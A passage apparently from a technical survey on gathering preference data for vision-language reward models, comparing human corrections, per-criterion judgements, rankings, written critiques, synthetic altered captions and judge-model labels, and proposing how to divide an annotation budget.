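*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested the corrections on LLaVA 1.5. Training on them reduced the share of the model's responses with an invented object on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 28.5%. Training instead on pairs of the model's own responses to the same prompts, labelled by another model, reduced it to 10.1%. When the researchers replaced the winners in those pairs with the human corrections, the share rose to 25.7%, even though the corrections were more accurate.

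They give two explanations. The model may have used the human wording as a shortcut, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a text-only model could usually pick out the corrected version. The original errors also came from models that make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, arguing that DPO teaches a model little from a response it would almost never write. DPO multiplies each update by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows. Suppose training raises the probability of a corrected response from $e^{-60}$ to $e^{-50}$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its score rises by 5, so if the loser's score hasn't moved, the factor falls to $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007. The pair now has almost no effect on training, even though the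 model is still extremely unlikely to write the correction.

Yang and colleagues go further and say that DPO can never learn such a response, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model would become infinite. This is true only if the starting probability is exactly zero. Raising a response's probability from $e^{-60}$ to 1% adds about 0.55 to the measure of drift, which is a moderate amount. Every long response also has a tiny probability, even one the model has just written. It would be safer to claim that DPO learns such a response slowly.

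Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the corrections before DPO, so that the model no longer assigns them a low probability. The model first answers the prompts, and GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and revises the answers as little as possible. The researchers fine-tune the model on these revisions and on reference answers, then run DPO. They report that training on 4,800 examples gave a hallucination rate on AMBER 13.26% lower than the best earlier method's, which used 16,000 examples. Their method also includes image pairs like those in mDPO, so the corrections weren't the only difference.

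Data collectors should have annotators correct responses from the model that will be trained on the corrections. Existing corrections lose some of their value when the developer moves to a new model.

### Checking one claim at a time

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues labelled the pairs by splitting each response into separate claims:

1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so the responses share a style.
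2. A language model extracts the factual claims from each response and drops the opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is one of the mugs green?"
4. A vision language model answers from the image, and a claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes".
5. The response with fewer rejected claims wins.

If the checking model makes no mistakes, A has no rejected claims and B has one. C might have two, one that there is a kettle and one that it is coming to the boil. One invention can therefore add more rejected claims than another just because the response describes it in more detail.

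The method also can't rank A above D ("A kitchen."). Neither contains a false claim, so they tie and produce no training pair. Worse, D beats B and C, which would teach the model to say as little as possible. Yu and colleagues drop pairs with very short winners until winners and losers differ in average length by less than one word.

Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when the same model scored whole responses. Both rates are raised by counting evaluators as agreeing if they thought the winner was at least as good as the loser. LLaVA 1.5 invented objects in 20.6% of responses after training on the claim-based labels and in 53.1% after training on the whole-response scores, which is hardly better than no training. After four rounds with 4,000 prompts each, the rate was 10.5%. The larger model that checked the claims had a rate of 12.6%, so it was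 better at checking claims than at avoiding errors in its own descriptions.

People could check claims in the same way. When Singla and colleagues had annotators check short answers, the annotators agreed far more often than annotators usually do about whole responses. Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to the claim-based pairs reduced hallucination further.

### How often criteria favour different responses

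Neither method records that someone preferred B for its detail. To record that, annotators have to judge each criterion separately. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had nine PhD students do this for pairs of responses about images. On open-ended prompts, the criteria were completeness, use of visual detail, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. On reasoning problems, they included logic and conciseness. Three annotators judged each pair, one criterion at a time, and gave a short reason.

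At least two criteria favoured different responses in 68.9% of the open-ended pairs and 86.5% of the reasoning pairs. Xiong and colleagues selected for conflict, so these rates don't show how common it is among unselected pairs. They removed pairs on which three judge models agreed, and the last filter mainly kept pairs with conflicting criteria. The benchmark has 315 pairs with conflicting criteria from a starting pool of 3,538, so the rate in that pool was at least 8.9%.

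In *Learning What Matters*, Chen and colleagues had judge models compare the responses in 414,000 pairs on three criteria each and overall. All three criteria matched the overall preference in 64.3% of pairs. In the rest, at least one criterion was a tie or favoured the other response, so at most 35.7% of pairs had a criterion that conflicted outright with the overall preference. This limit is rough because the labels came from models, which may let their overall impression influence the separate judgements.

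Annotators seem to agree more when they judge each criterion separately. Average kappa in *Multi-Crit* was 0.72 for open-ended prompts and 0.81 for reasoning, well above the 0.54 implied by the VisionArena experts' overall judgements without ties. The pairs, annotators and instructions all differed, so the criteria may explain only part of the gap. Judging several criteria also takes time. The project took 289 hours, which works out to about 98 seconds per judgement, or eight minutes per person for each pair, if three people judged all 707 shortlisted pairs on five criteria.

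The benchmark also tests whether judge models can assess each criterion separately. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 25 models tested in 2025, got every criterion right for 32.8% of open-ended pairs and 53.2% of reasoning pairs. The model was right on about 70% of single judgements, and each open-ended pair had between three and four of them, so independent errors would produce roughly the 32.8% figure.

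Training on overall preferences didn't reliably help models judge criteria separately. On open-ended pairs where the criteria conflicted, the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred different responses for at least two conflicting criteria 36.1% of the time. Of two reward models built on it, R1-Reward did so 45.6% of the time and UnifiedReward 16.5%. UnifiedReward had mostly learned to pick one response and prefer it on every criterion.

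### Predicting which criteria matter

A reward model that uses criteria needs to know which ones apply. Harmful content rarely matters for a photograph of mugs, and geometry never does. The model in *Learning What Matters*, VL-MDR, chooses from 21 criteria, including object counting, object location, emotion, privacy and diagram reasoning. It works as follows:

1. It reads the image and prompt, estimates how relevant each criterion is, and keeps the top three.
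2. From the same reading, it gives each of the three a weight, and the weights add up to one.
3. It reads the response and produces a score for every criterion.
4. The final reward is the weighted average of the three relevant scores:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and zero for criteria outside the top three, and $s_k$ is the response's score on it.

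The model picks the criteria before it reads any response, so A and B are scored on the same ones. Suppose it picks scene, location and attributes, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If A scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, its reward is 0.75. If B scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its reward is 0.55, and the 0.2 shows that B's problem is an attribute, in this case the colour. If a response invents a kettle, it is less obvious which criterion should get the low score, because none of the 21 criteria is simply whether an object exists.

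Chen and colleagues compared versions of the model trained on the same 200,000 pairs:

| Version | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.55% |
| 21 scores, without labels for which response won on each criterion | 68.72% |
| Seven broader criteria, with those labels | 67.12% |
| 21 criteria with labels, no selection | 69.77% |
| Full model | 70.81% |

About two-thirds of the total gain came from the structure alone, before the model learned which response won on each criterion. The criterion labels added about two points. Three judge models produced those labels, so the table doesn't show what human labels would add.

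With all 321,000 pairs, the full model reached 73.06%, practically the same as the 72.98% reached by Skywork-VL-Reward, which gives a single overall score. Chen and colleagues also used both models to choose pairs for DPO, and the resulting models tied on LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench. Criteria are therefore useful mostly because they show a developer what a response did badly, with almost no extra compute needed to run the model. The benchmarks test only the overall choice, so they don't show whether the criterion scores match those people would give.

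### Writing the criterion in words

A fixed list of criteria always leaves something out. *Omni-Reward* instead takes the criterion as free text and gives it to the reward model with the image, prompt and response. The training loss is still Bradley-Terry. The preferred response can change with the criterion, so response A might beat response B under "prefer the answer with no false statement" but lose to it under "prefer the answer that mentions more of what is in the picture". If a dataset includes both records, no rule about length or style that ignores the criterion can fit them both.

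Of the 317,000 training pairs, 69,000 had a criterion. GPT-4o wrote these criteria, and three other models checked the labels. Removing these pairs reduced accuracy on questions about images from 60.2% to 49.8%, with ties counted. Without them, the model saw no criteria in training, so some of the difference must come from learning the format. The full model scored 76.3% on VL-RewardBench, which tests general preferences, so learning to follow criteria evidently didn't make it bad at ordinary comparisons.

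People wrote the criteria for the test set. The three PhD students who annotated it threw out 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because their preferences conflicted. A free-text criterion can be as ambiguous as the overall judgement it replaces. If the criterion were "more useful", for example, annotators would disagree about A and B as much as before.

### Learning the reason before the score

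The annotators who ranked responses for *MM-RLHF* also wrote down their reasons. Zhang and colleagues used these to train a reward model that writes a critique of each response before scoring it. One part learns to write the critique $c$, word by word, and another learns to score the response with the critique in view:

$$L=-\sum_t\log\pi(c_t|c_{<t},x,y)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w)-r(x,y_l,c_l)\big).$$

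The first term applies to the critiques of both responses. The scorer takes the reference critiques as input during training and the model's own critiques once it is in use.

Annotators' reasons tend to be short, such as "no kettle in the photo". GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques and was told not to add anything speculative. Zhang and colleagues tested each step on 170 pairs from their own data. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts for which the model ordered every pair correctly.

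| Training and use | Pairs correct | Every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 75% | 50% |
| Short human reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
| Expanded reasons in training, human reasons supplied at scoring | 93% | 87% |

The difference between giving no reasons and giving short ones is about seven pairs, which could be chance. Expanded reasons raised accuracy on long answers from 70% to 100% but lowered it on short answers from 79% to 71%. This would make sense if critiques mainly help the model find errors in long texts, though each category had few examples. The last row is an upper limit because the annotators who wrote those reasons had also ranked the responses, so their reasons could reveal the ranking.

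The method did worse than an ordinary scorer in a larger test. In *BaseReward*, a team with the same lead author, Zhang, trained both kinds of reward model from the same underlying model on the same 200,000 or so pairs. The ordinary scorer got 70.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, while the critique-based one got 60.4% and 62.8%. This time, GPT-4o wrote the reasons. The researchers say that human reasons did slightly better in the original work but are hard to collect at scale.

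The critique-based model did score higher on safety, 78.5% to 42.9%. R1-Reward, which reasons at length about both responses before picking one, scored 76.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, beating the ordinary scorer, but lost to it on VL-RewardBench with 71.4%. So writing before judging can help, depending on the task and the training. Most of the evidence for paying people to write the reasons comes from 170 pairs.

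Reasons can also serve other purposes, such as showing why two annotators disagreed. But a collector should decide in advance how to use them in training. Zhang and colleagues concede that current alignment methods underuse the detail in *MM-RLHF*, including the annotators' separate ratings.

### The mugs in three formats

An annotator asked for corrections would change one word in B and delete the mention of the kettle from C. The corrected C has 12 words instead of 23, so length alone is enough to identify the preferred version. Annotators often add words too, and in RLHF-V the corrected version was usually longer. A and D contain nothing false, so they produce no training pair, although one is a good answer and the other is nearly useless.

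An annotator asked about separate criteria might fill in this table:

| Criterion | A against B | A against C | A against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | A | A | Tie |
| Covers what is visible | B | C | A |
| Clear wording | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Unlike pairwise labels, the table shows that A beats C and D for different reasons. It doesn't show whether A or B is better overall, because it doesn't show how much extra detail makes up for a false colour. An annotator who ranks the responses A, D, B, C prefers A to B. That annotator may have put D above B because they care a great deal about false statements, but the ranking alone doesn't show the reason.

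| Format | What it adds | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The right words, and where the error was | Reading one response and rewriting parts of it; no published time | Taste, omissions, and facts the image doesn't settle |
| Criterion table | Which qualities favour which response | Perhaps 100 seconds per criterion | Criteria that conflict, or that the list leaves out |
| Group ranking | An overall order, with all the trade-offs made | Perhaps twice as long as one pair | The reason for the order, and what a better answer would say |

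A correction can also produce a better response than any the models wrote. Once an annotator changes "green" to "red", B is accurate and more detailed than A, and many annotators would put it first. A collector could therefore have one annotator correct the most detailed response in a group and another rank the corrected version with the rest. A model could then learn the right colour from the correction and whether people want the extra detail from the ranking.

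None of these studies compared corrections with rankings by having separate groups of annotators work on the same responses for the same number of hours. Such a test should train a model on each kind of data and measure hallucination separately from people's overall preference between the models' answers. Training on corrections would probably reduce hallucination more, but people would be more likely to prefer the answers of the model trained on rankings, because rankings also reflect length, detail and tone.

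## When labels made without people are enough

A program can make preference pairs without anyone judging a response. If a reward model learns as much from those pairs, it is hard to justify collecting corrections, rankings and written reasons, even though they get more out of an annotator's time. The argument is that the choice of responses to compare matters more than who labels them or how detailed the labels are.

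### A scoring head trained on altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, gives the strongest support for the objection. Its reward model is trained on image captions and damaged copies of them. In about two-thirds of the pairs, a program swaps words for colour, number, size or position. For example, Response A would be labelled better than "Four mugs, three green and one red." In the other pairs, the program adds the end of another caption, shuffles and drops sentences, or substitutes a different image's caption. Making 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core.

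The reward model itself is a frozen vision language model from the Qwen3-VL family with a very small scoring head. For each token $t$ of a response $y$, the frozen model produces a list of numbers $h_t$ at one of its middle layers. The head averages these lists and takes a weighted sum:

$$s(y) = w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t.$$

Training changes only the weights $w$, and the smallest version has 2,048 of them. The Bradley-Terry loss compares each good caption with all eight bad captions in its batch.

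People still contributed to this reward model by writing the captions and labeling the benchmark that the researchers used to choose which layer to read. In one test, a middle layer was 5.8 points more accurate than the last layer.

The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On MMRB2, however, the head scored 59.9%, while prompting the same frozen model to act as a judge scored 64.6%. The head takes much less compute to run because it doesn't generate text.

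### What an altered copy teaches

If every losing caption came from another image, a head could succeed by matching topics. Topic matching would not separate Response A from its altered copy, since both are about mugs. Using altered copies as losing captions avoids this problem because they keep the topic and change a fact. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the original captions are right about that fact. As with a soft label for a split vote, the loss is lowest when the score gap between the right and wrong versions is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If 90% of the captions are right, the gap is 2.2, so the method can still work when some captions are wrong.

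The researchers also tried pairs in which a human caption beat one written by a model. The resulting head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, because it had learned to recognise human writing. Training on altered copies avoids that shortcut but can teach others. On questions about safety and bias, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version 18.7%. The smaller one favoured short responses and the larger one long responses. Most training pairs had matched lengths, but the loss also compares captions of different images, whose lengths don't match.

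### Equal numbers of pairs

The main comparison used the 2-billion-parameter model, with 15,000 altered-caption pairs and 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. The last column leaves out the questions that RLAIF-V shares with VL-RewardBench. The Multimodal RewardBench column leaves out safety, bias and simple visual questions.

| Training pairs and method | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
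|---|---|---|---|
| Altered captions, word changes only, frozen model | 57.4% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Altered captions, all kinds of change, frozen model | 58.4% | 67.9% | Not reported |
| RLAIF-V, frozen model | 54.4% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V, whole language model trained | 61.3% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

Altered captions have a clear advantage over the RLAIF-V pairs only when the model is frozen. In that setting, they were better by three to four points on the first benchmark and two to five on the second. When the researchers trained the whole language model on the RLAIF-V pairs, its score on Multimodal RewardBench was higher than those of the heads trained on the frozen model, and it came close to the best of them on the questions without overlap. The table has no matching run with altered captions, though they did better in a separate, shorter experiment that trained the whole model on each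 kind of data.

The captions were also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the same number of pairs contained much more text. More importantly, a model labelled the RLAIF-V pairs by checking their claims, so the experiment compares two automatic methods and can't show that altered captions are better than human labels.

### Two heads with the same benchmark score

The choice of pairs did change what a head learned. Let $d$ be the difference between the averaged lists for the winner and loser of a pair. With ordinary weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the best weights satisfy

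$$w=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta w^{\top}d)\,d\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that scales the scores. The weights are an average of the differences, and the pairs that the head is most likely to misorder count most. Training on different pairs changes the average. The optimiser that the researchers used doesn't solve this equation exactly, so they tested the prediction.

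They sorted the altered captions by how much each change lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. On its reasoning questions, the first head led 63.4% to 56.8%.

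CLIP processes only the start of a long caption, and in 43% of all pairs the altered word came too late for it to detect. The two sets may therefore differ in where the change occurs as well as in how visible it is. Either way, someone choosing between the heads by the first benchmark would have missed a 6.4-point difference in judging hallucination, which did show up in the category scores on a second benchmark.

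### Training on the model's own mistakes

The researchers then replaced the altered captions with the vision language model's own answers. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and a program marked the answers right or wrong. It checked captions for mentions of objects that weren't in the image. The researchers trained the head on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong answers.

When the new head chose the best of 16 captions, 32.1% of its choices mentioned an invented object, averaged over four tests, compared with 37.1% of the model's ordinary captions. Selection by a head trained on altered captions raised the rate to 39.7%. Perfect selection would have lowered it to 7.7%, so the new head achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

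Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but the score on MMRB2's reasoning questions rose slightly, from 53.3% to 54.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the VL-RewardBench score also rose, but only when training started from the altered-caption head. So the two goals sometimes conflict. The same program supplied the caption labels and measured the result, and nobody checked whether the chosen captions left out more of what was in the image.

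Hu and colleagues, who built MMRB2, found a much closer link between benchmark scores and selection. They had seven judge models pick the best of eight responses, and the results correlated with the judges' MMRB2 scores at above 0.8 in every test. Their judges varied widely in ability, whereas the heads were often within a few points of one another. A benchmark may separate good judges from poor ones without helping to choose between two similar reward models.

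In a DPO experiment from the same study, training on pairs that the program had labelled reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 44.6% to 41.4%. Training on randomly chosen pairs reduced it to 41.2%, so the improvement is not evidence that the program's labels helped. Anyone who tests preference labels by training on them should include a run with random ones.

### Labels from GPT-4V

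A judge model can label natural responses, which are needed instead of altered captions when the question is which answer is more useful. In an early test reported in *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4V agreed with three human annotators 83.1% of the time on 100 comparisons. The later version, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reported 76% agreement on 200 comparisons, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. With samples this small, the drop could be chance. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with one another 69% of the time.

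VLFeedback covers 82,400 prompts, with responses from a pool of 12 models. GPT-4V rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Labelling the four responses to a prompt cost about $0.004, so the whole dataset would come to about $330. A single human preference for LLaVA-RLHF cost $0.30.

GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models and gave its own responses the highest average rating by far. They may have been the best, but a judge can also favour its own style. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's labels with two simple rules for choosing the preferred response. Their starting model scored 1,439 on the perception part of MME. Training on GPT-4V's labels raised this to 1,540, while always preferring GPT-4V's own response lowered it to 1,210 and always preferring the longest response lowered it to 1,334. The labels therefore contained useful information beyond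 which model wrote a response and how long it was.

The comparison with human data used 1,400 VLFeedback pairs, labelled by GPT-4V, and the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The GPT-4V pairs improved perception and general ability but hardly affected hallucination. The corrections reduced hallucination but lowered some general scores. This is expected, since RLHF-V's annotators were instructed to correct only hallucinations. The prompts and responses also differed, so the result is weak evidence about whether people or GPT-4V make better labels.

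The sample was also very small for VLFeedback. Li and colleagues found that performance barely changed until training used about a fifth of the dataset (about 80,000 pairs). A fair test would have people and a judge model label the same pairs, then train a separate model on each set of labels.

### Preferences learned from text

Some of what makes an answer good has nothing to do with the image, and text preferences are much more plentiful than preferences about images. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, used them to train a reward model that writes its reasoning before choosing a response:

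1. The model learned to reason about preferences from 40,000 text examples with explanations, then trained by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences.
2. It trained on 20,000 examples from image and video datasets, with a caption in place of each picture or video. It then learned to give the same verdicts from the visual input.
3. It trained by reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples with the original images and videos.

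An 8-billion-parameter model trained with all the stages scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training on the same visual data. Accuracy was 68.8% without the text stage and 72.6% without the last stage. Most of the gain therefore came from text, though the 68.8% run also lacked the examples that taught the model how to lay out its reasoning.

*MSRL* still needed preferences about images. Its captioned examples came from image and video preference data, so even the run without the last stage used labels that people or models had made for visual tasks. It is also unclear what transfers from text to images, because the pattern of gains differed between model sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved most on general questions, by 18.2 points, and least on hallucination, by 3.7. In the 4-billion-parameter model, hallucination improved by 15.1 points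 and general questions by 5.8. A collector can reasonably start from a reward model trained on text, but should test it on images before cutting the budget for image labels.

### Judge models and people on MMRB2

MMRB2 seems to show that people are far better judges than models. Human agreement was 95.6% on its three tasks with generated images, where Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.2%. Across all four tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%, GPT-5 72.2% and GPT-4o 59.7%.

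The comparison favours people, because MMRB2's filters kept pairs on which the annotators agreed and dropped pairs that were easy for judge models. At the 13% error rate estimated earlier, a new annotator would match even unanimous labels only about 87% of the time. Having new annotators label the finished benchmark would show how often they match its labels.

The part of MMRB2 closest to ordinary answers about images is a set of reasoning questions with text-only responses. GPT-5 scored 83.8% on these questions, and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.9%. When one response contained an image and the other only text, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if the better response had the image and 38.9% if the better response was text-only. A judge model applies the same bias to every label, whereas an annotator who always favoured illustrated answers would be easy to spot and replace.

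Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't fix this. Taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by only about one point for GPT and Gemini models, and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Adding human annotators helps more, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

Small judges have caught up quickly on this benchmark. In March 2026, Kumar, Feng and Tang reported 77.0% in *MJ1* with a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Their judge describes the images, splits each response into claims, checks the claims against its description, and then scores the responses. Training also rewarded it for reversing its verdict when the responses swapped places. Before they added that reward, it chose the first response about twice as often as the second.

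### Judges in late 2026

MMRB2's published scores mostly predate the models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the newest judges. More recent tests cover other tasks, and they show higher agreement with people on narrower questions. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human annotators on over 98% of specific questions about generated images. On a broader comparison, a repeat run of Gemini 3.1 Pro and runs of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched people 91% to 92% of the time.

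Models agree less with people when the judgement is less definite. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between GPT-5.5 and the majority of annotators, while pairs of human experts averaged 0.72. GPT-5.4 reached 0.40, and adding a one-sentence request for more conservative judgements raised its kappa to 0.48.

Model judges can agree with one another and still differ from people. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a paper on safety, reports a kappa of 0.68 between GPT-5 and human annotators, and 0.82 and 0.83 between GPT-5 and two other models. The paper treats both results as evidence that GPT-5 is reliable, but the higher figures could equally come from mistakes that the models share.

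Reference answers help different judges give similar scores. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash grade the same answers to visual puzzles with the same references. GPT-6 Astra's score was between 50.8% and 54.2%, depending on the judge. That is close enough for most purposes, but GPT-5.6 Terra was consistently the strictest, so a project that changes judges halfway through should regrade the earlier answers.

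These results make a reasonable case for using a current judge model on narrow questions about an image. For an overall preference between two long answers, a collector should compare the judge's labels with people's labels on the project's own data.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The collector should start with a pilot in which two people label the same 200 pairs, recording separately whether each response is correct and which they prefer. A judge model should label the same pairs, seeing the responses in both orders. If the judge agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other, and its verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped, it can probably label similar pairs. The collector should check each kind of question separately, because a good average can hide a bias like GPT-5's for illustrated answers. Evidence supports comparing the judge with people on the same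 pairs, but the number 200 is a judgement, and it leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The rest of the budget can then follow the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example from the mugs | What to buy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program or judge model can check it | Is one mug green? | Automatic labels, with people checking a sample | Evidence, mostly from narrow questions |
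| People can settle it but the judge often fails | Is there a small fifth mug in the background? | One human label per pair, on many different images | Calculation that assumes independent mistakes |
| Careful people disagree | Does B's extra detail make up for the wrong colour? | Several annotators, with every vote stored | Evidence that such disagreement exists; the number of annotators is a judgement |
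| Several usable answers involve trade-offs | Which of the four responses is best overall? | A ranking, or the best and worst | Calculation and timings on simpler tasks |
| Every answer contains an error | Only B and C are available | A correction | Evidence for reducing hallucination, but no published time per correction |

Altered captions fit the first row. They can be used to train a model to detect a wrong colour or number, and a collector can make as many as needed at low cost. They don't contain the model's own mistakes, so they shouldn't be the only training data or the test set.

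One way to divide 100 hours of annotator time is to use about 6 hours for the pilot, at 55 seconds per pair, 26 hours for a test set and 8 hours for checking 500 automatic labels. The test set has 300 groups of four responses, and three people rank each group at 103 seconds per ranking. That leaves 60 hours for training data. If a correction takes three minutes, annotators can make 400 in 20 hours. In the RLHF-V experiment, 200 corrections matched 2,200 preferences. The other 40 hours are enough for about 1,400 rankings or 2,600 single pairwise labels.

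The times are illustrative and the division is a judgement. A quarter of the hours goes to a test set because the two heads with nearly identical benchmark scores show what can go wrong without one. The test set's responses should come from the model that the reward model will be used on, and the collector should replace at least some of them when that model changes.
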